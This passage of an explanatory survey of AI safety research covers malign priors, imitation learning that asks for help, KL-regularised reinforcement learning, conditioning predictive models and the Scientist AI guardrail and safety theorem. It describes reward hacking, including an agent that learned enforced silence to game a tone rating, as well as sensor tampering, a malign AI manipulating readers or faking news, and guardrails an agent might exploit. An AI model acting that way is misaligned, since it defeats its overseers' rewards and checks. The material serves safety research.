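The speed prior penalises programs for their running time, so it gives simulated civilisations little weight. In the version described earlier, a simulation that takes 2^400 steps incurs a penalty of 400 bits. A direct simulation of our universe has a similar penalty, so a fast approximate model probably gets the most weight. This avoids evolved agents in most cases, but Hubinger's concern about what fast programs contain still applies.

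Xu also considers choosing the universal machine at random, for example by basing it on precise historical data that agents would need a lot of computation to simulate. The agents could then no longer concentrate on people whose machine favours them, which removes the 20 to 30 bits that Xu assigns to that advantage. However, the agents' program in the earlier table would still win if its output were easy to read. Agents who could coordinate across universes might also recover some of the lost advantage.

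Jessica Taylor has worked on benign induction, her term for prediction in which no agent inside a hypothesis gains influence over the forecasts. If agents gain an advantage by considering only data that feed important decisions, one approach is to build that focus into the prior. Every hypothesis would then benefit from it, and the agents would lose their advantage in selecting our recording. But designers would have to define an important decision precisely enough for a program to recognise one, and any advantage the agents have in the rule for reading the output would remain.

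Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism changes what the hypotheses describe. Its first part, infra-Bayesianism, deals with worlds too complicated for any of a system's hypotheses to describe exactly. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, gives the example of a system with no good model of the bits in every second position of a sequence. An ordinary Bayesian might treat those bits as fair coin flips, and would then assign zero probability to exactly a third of them being 1s in the long run. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, which can include one where a third of those bits are 1s, along with many others. The system then chooses the action with the best result under the least favourable distribution in the set.

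The physicalist part of the theory addresses malign priors. A physicalist hypothesis describes a universe and the computations that run in it. The system locates itself by checking which universes contain its own computation, so it doesn't need a separate rule that points to its sensors. In the earlier example, this would remove the 400 bits that the direct program needs to read the camera, which would also remove the main advantage of agents whose output is easy to read. But the theory is designed for agents that choose actions, so using it would give up the simple separation between M and a system that acts.

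Christiano's own proposal is to replace simplicity with human judgement. Christiano, in *Better priors as a safety problem*, argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network need more data and generalise in ways that people don't endorse. A companion post, *Learning the prior*, suggests searching for a text of background assumptions, Z, that gets the highest value of

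log(probability people give Z) + log(probability people give the data after reading Z)

People would then use the best Z to answer new questions, and a network would learn to imitate their answers. The first term replaces program length. In the leap-year example, M gave more weight to the rule "every fourth year" because it was 10 bits shorter. People who know how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun might instead favour the rule with exceptions and so predict 2100 correctly. They could also reject a hypothesis about simulators that they found absurd, no matter how short its program was.

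For a hard question, Z might have to contain more than anyone could read. People would then need AI systems to search and explain it, and the forecasts would be only as trustworthy as those systems.

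## Predicting people and other agents

In *Learning the prior*, a network learns to predict what people would answer. A predictor can also forecast what a person will do next, and a computer can then take the predicted action. Suppose the tape records every payment decision made by a town's treasurer. While the treasurer is away, a computer draws each decision from the predictor's probabilities and sends it to the bank. If the probabilities are exact, the bank is as likely to receive any given decision as it would be with the treasurer at work.

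The predictor still has no goal, but the treasurer chose the recorded payments for their effects, so the predicted payments serve the same purposes. If the tape recorded an AI system that hijacks its own reward, an accurate predictor connected to the same controls would hijack that reward too. Even if the 2011 claim that a predictor is "not dangerous in itself" is true, the safety of this use depends on which agent the system predicts and what happens when a prediction is wrong.

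Cohen and Hutter find it reassuring if the system predicts people, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. They expect an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligence taking over the world to write what a human author would, and human authors can't produce a plan that would work in reality.

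Cohen and Hutter also answer a 2019 argument by Krueger that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would". A predictor that favours short programs might adopt the simpler rule and seize power to make certain of X. They reply that even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing power, so ordinary data distinguish the two rules. The reply is weaker for situations unlike any in the data, since the data contain no examples of people using powers that nobody has had.

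### When errors become actions

While the treasurer works, the treasurer's choices generate the tape, and the convergence theorem limits the predictor's total error. Once the computer takes over, its own samples become part of the tape. One odd payment can prompt replies that the treasurer would never have received, which leaves the predictor with little data for its next forecasts.

Dominance doesn't prevent this, because it sets a minimum probability for everything the treasurer might do but no maximum for things the treasurer would never do. Giving such an action one chance in a million adds almost nothing to the forecast's log loss, but a computer that chooses its actions by sampling from the forecast will sometimes take it.

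*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews earlier attempts to limit these errors. In one, an imitator with an error rate of ε in situations the demonstrator encounters could make up to T²ε errors over T actions of its own. With an error rate of 0.01 percent and 100 actions, the limit is 1 error, compared with 0.01 if errors didn't lead to new situations. These results also assume that the world restarts after each episode, so they don't apply when a mistake has permanent effects, such as a town losing its savings.

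### An imitator that asks for help

Their own imitator acts in a world that never restarts, and it lets the demonstrator choose when its leading hypotheses make different predictions. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the demonstrator's choices, with a starting weight that might be 2^(−program length). The imitator updates these weights only on the demonstrator's choices, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence.

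At each step, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

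Suppose α is 5 percent and the treasurer's computer has three hypotheses about an invoice.

| Hypothesis | Share of the weight | Pay it | Hold it | Send the money to an unknown account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 9% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

B has 9 of the 99 percent of the weight counted so far, so the imitator keeps it. C has 1 percent of the total, so the imitator drops it. The lower of the probabilities under A and B is 50 percent for paying, 30 percent for holding and zero for the unknown account, which leaves a 20 percent chance of asking the treasurer. An imitator that used an ordinary weighted average would send the money to the unknown account 0.6 percent of the time.

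If A is the true hypothesis, the treasurer's choices add 14 percentage points to paying and 6 to holding. The invoice is then held 36 percent of the time, which is 1.2 times as often as if the treasurer made every decision. This is the largest increase possible with a 20 percent chance of asking, because the imitator never gives an action more than its true probability p, and asking adds θp, where θ is the chance of asking. No action therefore becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely, and an action the treasurer would never take still has probability zero.

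Over many steps, these factors multiply. If the chances of asking never add up to more than 5, any outcome becomes at most e^5, or about 148, times as likely. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance would then have at most a 1 in 6,700 chance.

This reasoning needs three assumptions. First, the true hypothesis must be among those the imitator considers (realizability). Second, it must stay in the kept set. The paper proves that a true hypothesis with starting weight w stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α must be much smaller than w. Third, the reactions of the bank and the treasurer to a payment must not depend on who chose it.

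### How often it asks, and what the bound is worth

Cohen and colleagues limit the requests for help through the sum of the cubes of θ:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ S, where S = A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

Here A is the number of available actions. Because the sum of cubes is finite, requests become rare, but they need not stop. If θ were 1/√n at step n, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

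The paper uses this limit to bound how much likelier an event becomes over t steps. If the event has probability p when the demonstrator always acts, the imitator brings it about, with the true hypothesis always in the kept set, with a probability of at most roughly

t²S / (L − 3 ln(L/3))³, where L = ln(t²S / 27p)

The bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Suppose there are three actions, w is 10 percent and α is 0.1 percent. The true hypothesis then stays in the kept set with a probability of at least 99 percent, and S is about 756 billion. Over 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 100 percent only if p is below about 10^(−396,000). For a bound of 1 percent, p must be below about 10^(−1,840,000), and the chance of losing the true hypothesis, which is up to 1 percent, must still be added to that bound. In practice, the theorem gives useful protection only against events that the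 demonstrator would essentially never cause.

The limit also grows steeply with the complexity of the person. M's error limit is only proportional to K(μ). For the imitator, however, a 100-bit hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−100), and α must be even smaller, so S exceeds 2^400. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator make the first choices alone, because the true hypothesis gains weight exponentially fast if the hypotheses disagree strongly about those choices.

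They also ran a small example in which the imitator does far better than its theorem guarantees. A travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, deciding on four features, such as a Michelin star. The imitator considers 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses about how often each client wants each feature, with α set to 10^(−14). After 1,000 steps of one run, the hypotheses it had kept gave one combination of features probabilities from 11 to 44 percent, so the imitator used the lowest, 11 percent.

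Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run. A client needed a restaurant in about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked in about 4 percent of those. No client quit, although clients leave once the choices clearly don't fit their tastes. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, S for this example is about 2 × 10^50. However, the list of hypotheses included the true demonstrator, and the researchers expect some mismatch when the demonstrator is a real person.

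### Keeping an optimiser close to a predictor

Predicting a person limits a system to roughly what that person can do. Developers who want more than that start with a network trained to predict text, called the base model, and train it further with rewards. The rewards reflect what people want only imperfectly, so developers also penalise the network for behaving differently from the base model.

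The penalty is the relative entropy used in the proof of the convergence theorem, also called KL divergence. It is the average of ln(probability under the trained system / probability under the base model) over what the trained system does. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A system that always does something the base model does one time in 1,000 has a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

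If the base model were the treasurer, this would rule out anything the treasurer would never do, because the penalty would be infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a Bayesian predictor of the treasurer gives no such protection. Suppose the treasurer never sends money to unknown accounts, but the predictor and the trained system both do so one time in 1,000. The trained system's divergence from the predictor is zero and the treasurer's divergence from the predictor is 0.001 nats, but the trained system's divergence from the treasurer is infinite.

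The paper's main theorem applies this to any event that hasn't happened before, such as the first payment above ten million. For every hypothesis about the treasurer, there is a rival hypothesis that agrees with it until the event and then searches for actions with nearly the highest possible reward. The rival needs extra instructions to describe the reward, the event and a number used in the search. Let Δ be the total length of these instructions, plus a constant for the rest of the code.

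Data from before the event cannot distinguish a hypothesis from its rival, as with the 20-bit deviation discussed earlier. The predictor therefore gives the switch to reward-seeking a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). By the theorem, once the event occurs, some policy gets nearly the highest reward the predictor considers possible, while its total divergence from the predictor over the rest of its life stays below about Δ bits.

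Suppose Δ is 40 bits. A computer that drew its actions from the predictor might make the switch about once in a trillion times, but an optimiser can choose to make it every time, for a single penalty of 40 bits. Averaged over the next million actions, that penalty is 0.00004 bits per action. This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's claim that an imitator would almost never behave this way by itself, because such an unlikely behaviour has to be picked out by a search for reward.

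More data about the treasurer hardly helps. The limit on the divergence doesn't depend on the amount of data, except that as simple events occur, the simplest one that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe. The paper proves that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. It compares this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

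The theorem shows that a policy with nearly the highest reward satisfies the constraint, but it doesn't show that training would find that policy. The danger also depends on the assumption that such a policy would be harmful, for example because the surest way to get reward is to take control of it. Total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be a worse constraint than KL divergence. Only actions that maximise reward would become more likely, even if the base model were a perfect copy of the treasurer.

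### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a trained agent wrote the teacher's. A second program rated how positive the tone of each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

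With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral (0.5). The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the penalty came from the first few replies, because once both speakers have been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force silence every time, but it used nearly all its allowance trying.

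A 10-nat limit lets an agent always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training data than from the model that predicts them.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent 84.7 percent. In longer conversations, which spread the same allowance over more tokens, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A low average divergence per token therefore doesn't reliably show that behaviour has changed little.

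The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it can be described as "get the most reward", whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The researchers also consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They trained only seven agents, and discarded one 10-nat agent that had learned to get much less reward than the others.

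Their remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the base model. As long as the true hypothesis is in the kept set, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the treasurer would, so the penalty for departing from it is at least as large as the penalty for departing from the treasurer. For example, if the treasurer holds an invoice 30 percent of the time and the imitator gives holding a probability of 20 percent, the penalty for always holding is 1.61 nats relative to the imitator, compared with 1.20 relative to the treasurer. But nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. The trained system would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and keeping it close to human behaviour limits how far it can exceed human ability.

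### Asking for text from a better world

Another approach is to leave out the optimiser and choose prompts carefully. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as an observation. A language model that works as a pure predictor then continues the prompt with whatever would most probably follow if that text had appeared in its training data.

They gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report", the name of a research group's series, it wrote a report that claimed to present one. The added words made a serious attempt more likely, but the report could still claim a solution that doesn't work.

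One could go further and ask for a research paper from 2050, but the most likely author may not be human. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, and almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Similarly, if people are unlikely to solve alignment soon, a full solution dated next year may be more likely to come from a malign AI trying to manipulate its readers than from people.

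Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people publishing a solution within a year, and 1 in 1,000 to a malign superintelligence already existing and publishing something that looks like one. If an apparent solution is published, the odds are 10 to 1 that the AI wrote it, or about 91 percent. If people had a 10 percent chance instead, the probability that the AI wrote it would be about 1 percent. The same prompt is therefore safer when people were already likely to succeed.

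A model can guess what a malign superintelligence would write without being superintelligent itself or having seen any text by one. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries their best to do what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust. They discuss eight possible solutions and object to each.

| What to ask for | Why it might help | Objection |
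|---|---|---|
| Proofs that a machine can check | A false proof fails, whoever wrote it | Few useful answers take this form, and the checker may have flaws |
| Text from a world where a disaster has stopped chip production | Nobody there can build a powerful AI | One may already exist and have faked the news |
| Text from the past | Powerful AIs were less likely then | An invented past contradicts the model's data, so fiction or deceit may explain it better |
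| Text from a world that builds AI by a safer method | An AI author is more likely to be benign | People must already know of such a method |
| Advice on what to ask | People are more likely to solve this than all of alignment | A malign AI may be the likeliest source of the advice too |
| Many short pieces of research | Each leaves little time for anyone to build a dangerous AI | More samples mean more chances of a harmful one |
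| Text from a model that never saw AI-written text | The model may learn to predict only human authors | Some AI text may slip in, and an AI could get people to write for it |
| Nothing beyond human ability | Human authors remain the most likely | The method can't then provide superhuman work |

The second row shows how the objections limit the benefit. Suppose a nuclear war has a 1 percent chance, and the surviving researchers would then have a 10 percent chance of solving alignment over many quiet decades. The chance of both is 1 in 1,000, ten times higher than before. But there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a superintelligence already exists and could fake reports of a war. The AI's share falls from 91 percent to 50 percent, and a more elaborate disaster would raise it again.

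The total risk from many short pieces of research depends on whether the model itself is uncertain about who wrote them or only its users are. If each of 100 pieces has an independent 1 percent chance of a malign author, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. But if the model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer and only its users don't know which, either all the pieces are bad or none are, and the total risk stays at 1 percent. People also can't get a longer project by feeding one piece into the next prompt, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely to be human work.

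The same reasoning makes erasing answers less reassuring for a model that people steer with prompts, because a prompt saying that a rare random draw erased the answer is also evidence that someone tampered with the draw. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model should probably predict a world that contains no powerful AI, which would also stop predictors from influencing each other's forecasts.

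About a year later, *the case for predictive models* defended the approach and reported that it had largely failed to gain support. A critic in the comments argued that it would need larger models than ordinary reward training to get equally useful work. In the critic's example, if a future GPT-6 could speed up safety research tenfold with ordinary training, careful prompting might require waiting for GPT-8, which would be more dangerous because it would be more capable. The defender replied that companies would build the larger models anyway, and that reward training would also become riskier with them. The defence also concedes that a little extra software to propose actions and evaluate the predicted results would turn a strong predictor into an agent.

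### Do language models predict authors?

These proposals assume that a language model works like a predictor of documents. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent that deceives its developers. They expect large models to represent much of the world, because what people write depends on their surroundings as well as their character.

Their own tests with GPT-3.5 gave mixed results. One version ended an article it had written about AI by naming an "AI writer" as the author, as a predictor might if it had seen many such articles. The same version often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same text with an earlier date. This suggests that a request for a paper from 2050 would produce a present-day imitation of one. But the effect was erratic, and the model could reject an article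 dated 2050 yet accept it when dated 2100. Developers had also trained these versions to follow instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about prediction alone.

Newer studies provide indirect evidence. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a 2022 argument by Andreas that language models learn to represent the people who wrote the text, so that a prompt selects one of them. If so, a model should write differently when a prompt assigns it a different character. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested this on 145,090 posts and comments that language models had written as assigned characters. A classifier identified which of 43 characters had written a text 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent by chance. For texts by the model Gemma alone, it was right 50.8 percent of the time.

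The characters clearly affected the writing, but a simulation with a recognisable voice can still predict a real person badly. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) summarises research showing that adding a personal attribute to the prompt improves the match with real people only modestly on average, and that the results shift with the wording of the description. An accurate predictor may respond somewhat to wording, because the way someone writes is evidence about who they are. But it should give nearly the same answers when researchers describe the same person in two different ways.

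*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses a set-up closer to pure prediction. Base models receive a conversation, for example from Reddit, with no instructions. The prompt ends with the name of the next speaker, and the model continues the text. To be an accurate predictor in Solomonoff's sense, the model would have to give each possible reply the right probability, including replies that such a speaker would almost never send.

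## The Scientist AI: a predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

An accurate text predictor has to reproduce whatever a text's author would write, including lies and flattery. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to train a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true instead. They call their design the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes three uses for it: helping scientists with research, checking the actions of other AI systems before they take effect, and studying how to build more capable systems safely. Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

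LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, each of which a system can have to varying degrees. The Scientist AI is designed to have high intelligence but limited goals and limited means to act. M's lack of goals follows from its formula, but the Scientist AI is a trained neural network, so its designers have to show that training won't give it goals.

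The 2025 paper proposes that the predictor learn from a fixed dataset, keep no memory from one question to the next, and answer only questions that have a single correct answer. This last restriction matters because the probability of one event given another is a ratio. If the premise has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0, so training can't penalise any answer, and a hidden goal could determine which one the predictor gives. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting questions whose premise is impossible or extremely improbable, which limits the use of questions about invented worlds.

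### Checking actions against several theories

A year earlier, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied how a predictor could check an agent's actions. They imagine a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, although nobody knows which. If even the most pessimistic member thinks an action is unlikely to cause harm, the true probability of harm must be low. They bound the probability of harm by applying this idea to the theories that remain plausible given the data.

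The simpler bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of a die. It also assumes a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one, which starts with positive weight. The true theory's share of the weight then approaches 100 percent with probability 1. To check an action, we multiply each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and find the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, the probability of harm this theory predicts is always at least as high as the true theory's, but the result doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

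Data from an agent's actions are rarely independent, and the true theory may then never win outright, because a rival can make the same predictions for as long as we like. However, if the true theory starts with weight w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below δw. This allows a guardrail, a program that can block actions, to choose which theories to keep by the same rule, with the same threshold α, as the imitator that asks for help. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every step:

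true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept theory

Suppose an AI system proposes to change the settings of a town's water pumps, and there are three theories about the result.

| Theory | Share of the weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 9% | 30% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average is 4.5 percent, so a guardrail that allowed actions with an average risk below 10 percent would allow this one. With α at 5 percent, the guardrail keeps theories A and B, and the bound is 30 percent. But if the true theory started with a weight of 10 percent, this α guarantees only about a 50 percent chance that the bound holds. To guarantee a 95 percent chance, α must be below 0.5 percent. The guardrail then keeps C as well, and the bound rises to 90 percent, even though the true risk may be 1 percent.

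Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions to collect reward, but an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. When α was very small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. When α was near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were common. In between, the bound performed about as well as the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

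Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10 percent per action. If an agent takes 25 actions that each carry a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93 percent.

The bounds also require some way of recording harm. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when the sensors register it. The two fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the sensors. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. It can then block the first attempt at tampering, as long as tampering counts as harm under the true theory. The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute these weights exactly for realistic theories, and an agent might learn to exploit the errors in an approximation.

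### Separating facts from claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller design, which begins by converting all the training data into statements that are either true or false. A direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem counts as a fact. The design records almost everything else as a claim that somebody made, with its source and date. If a bank's director writes "our deposits are safe", the design records only that the director wrote this. The paper lists requirements for this conversion but doesn't provide a finished method.

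A neural network, Q, then learns to estimate the probability of any statement given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior P_n, obtained by updating a broad prior over causal models of the world on the n records. The prior might favour short descriptions, as M does. A second network, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that could account for a record. For the director's claim, it must suggest "the deposits are safe", and it might add "the director wants to prevent a run". Q estimates the probability of each.

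Suppose the deposits have an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the director has a 95 percent chance of writing the reassuring sentence if they are safe and a 90 percent chance if they aren't. A text predictor should give the sentence a probability of 94 percent, but reading it raises the probability that the deposits are safe only to about 81 percent. The podcaster Robert Wiblin describes the aim as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

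One objection is that nearly all the data outside mathematics and science are claims, so the network might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "most people would say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many records at once, such as the bank's accounts, an audit and the remarks of its rivals. A network that misread the factual form would have trouble making all of these consistent. They treat this as a premise that still needs testing.

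The design also addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a network to report what it internally represents as true. People can ask Q about a fact directly and inspect the statements the Explainer used. But its proponents concede this is only a partial solution, since a network might represent things it can't express in statements.

### Training that ignores consequences

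Training reduces a loss J, which measures how far Q is from P_n. The training is consequence-invariant, meaning that no update and no choice between saved versions of the network may depend on what happens after people use its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with the training of present AI assistants, which rewards answers that please people and so gives the assistants a stake in the effects of their answers.

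Q may still learn about consequences, for example that publishing a 99 percent forecast of a bank run would cause the run. But developers must not favour one version of Q over another because its forecast caused a run and so turned out to be accurate. The experiments with population-based training broke this rule by keeping the learners whose earlier outputs had made their later data easier to predict. Developers can still record what happened, add the records to a later dataset, and train a new predictor on it.

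Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Possible futures are interchangeable if swapping their labels would not change the past or any probability in the prior. Training is consequence-invariant if swapping these labels does not affect how it changes a predictor.

Suppose a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and any forecast between 25 and 75 percent for "right" is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the marker to 10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the marker is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above. But a predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this from both sides of 0. If it forecasts 75 percent at position 5, it must forecast 25 percent at −5, where steering to 10 would require 75 percent. It could still steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place.

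The paper proves that P_n has the symmetry. Q can lack it while still making errors, so the requirement applies only to how Q learns. The paper acknowledges that outsiders would find it hard to check whether the system meets this requirement by observing its behaviour.

### Who chooses among fixed points

The design treats publishing a forecast as an intervention rather than as ordinary evidence, meaning that somebody sets the forecast's value from outside. If we learn that a well-informed newspaper has forecast a 99 percent chance of a bank run, we have reason to think the bank was already in trouble. If we decide to print 99 percent ourselves, our decision may frighten depositors, but it isn't evidence about the bank's past.

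Q therefore answers questions of the form "What is the chance of a run if we publish q?", which have one correct answer for each q. In the weekly bank example, the answer is 5 percent for every q below 50 percent and 99 percent for the rest. A separate program, the scaffold, searches for values of q that remain correct after publication and finds 5 and 99 percent. It must choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If the criterion is to prefer less harm, it publishes 5 percent.

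When a question has no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to being correct. In the fire example, a forecast of 50 percent makes the town evacuate and a forecast of 49 percent doesn't, but both miss the resulting chance of deaths by about 50 percentage points. Since the two forecasts are almost equally accurate, the scaffold's criteria would have to take the deaths into account. The people who write the scaffold make this choice, not Q, so the safety of a self-fulfilling forecast depends on their criteria as well as on Q's honesty.

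### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses Q to estimate the probability of a specified harm H if it releases the answer and the probability if it withholds it. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

Suppose H is a bank run, which has a 5 percent chance if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 5 percent doesn't change that chance, so the scaffold releases it. Publishing a forecast of 99 percent would raise the chance to 99 percent, which increases the log-odds by 7.54, from −2.94 to 4.60. The scaffold withholds this forecast because the increase exceeds its threshold of 0.1, which allows the odds of harm to rise by at most about 10.5 percent.

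Many small increases can still add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by just under 0.1, the odds of harm would grow about 22,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the increase over the whole deployment. They assume that a system using P_n itself would stay within this limit, a condition they call guardrail adequacy. The rule for single answers doesn't guarantee this, so developers would have to check it for each use. The rule also works only if withholding an answer is a safe default, which may not be true when the answer is a fire warning.

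The same guardrail could check the actions of other AI systems. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says it would need to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Otherwise, it might miss the harm in a plan that the agent understands better.

### The safety theorem

Let a(Q) be how much the log-odds of H under P_n increase when people deploy Q behind its own guardrail instead of withholding every answer. A predictor Q is dangerous if a(Q) is greater than A_safe. Since Q also runs the guardrail, a dangerous Q will usually have underestimated the harm from its own answers.

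Training starts from a random network and involves further random choices, so we can ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor. The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands according to their loss J, and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

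Theorem 5.26 then states that at every step t of training:

probability that the predictor at step t is dangerous ≤ C_bad · R_shell

Suppose dangerous predictors make up at most one in a trillion of any band before training, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. Then, after any number of steps, at most one in a billion of the predictors in each band is dangerous. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each one, so it is also at most one in a billion.

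Sorting by loss is necessary because almost all random networks predict badly, and their harmlessness is little evidence about a capable network. The theorem compares the trained network with the very rare random networks that happen to predict equally well.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can directly compute the real ones. If C_bad were a trillion in this example, the theorem would allow a 100 percent chance of a dangerous predictor. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on premises that the paper supports with less formal arguments.

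| Part of the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows from the definitions of C_bad and R_shell | Proved |
| P_n is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell is very small | Argued to be plausible |
| C_bad is not too large | Argued to be plausible |
| Q approaches P_n with enough computing power | Assumed |
| A system that used P_n itself would be safe enough | Assumed, to be checked for each use |

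### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each user. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

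An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose the predictors in a band can differ from P_n in 10,000 independent directions, and only 100 of these affect the harm. If all directions are equally likely, those 100 account for 1 percent of the squared difference on average. If a predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 5 percent, the paper's bound puts the share of dangerous predictors below 10^(−89).

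Both calculations assume that errors are largely unrelated, but a single flaw can cause thousands of them. A network that had learned to rate flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in 1,000 had this flaw, and the flaw was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least one in 1,000.

The same is true of programs in M, whose starting weight depends only on their length, not on how many false predictions they will make. A short program can make many errors if they follow a simple rule, such as "underestimate whatever helps this plan". Random neural networks also favour simple functions, so counting errors may greatly understate how common such a pattern is. According to the paper, its example is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The paper also notes that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lay in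 directions where networks vary a lot, and it doesn't rule this out.

For C_bad, they argue that training receives no information about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This removes the most direct route to danger. But training finds some networks much more easily than others with the same loss, and goal-directed programs that predict well might be easy to find. The authors reply that such a program would either reveal itself in the Explainer's statements or have to keep making a pattern of errors, which the loss penalises.

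The penalty is weakest when a few errors are enough to cause harm. The paper's arguments for a small R_shell apply to harms that require either many errors or very large ones. A single wrong forecast about a reactor could cause a disaster, and predictors that make one such mistake may not be rare.

The theorem suggests a test in which researchers train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. If 1,000 randomly chosen predictors from a band were all safe, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of that band are dangerous.

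### Safety in the limit

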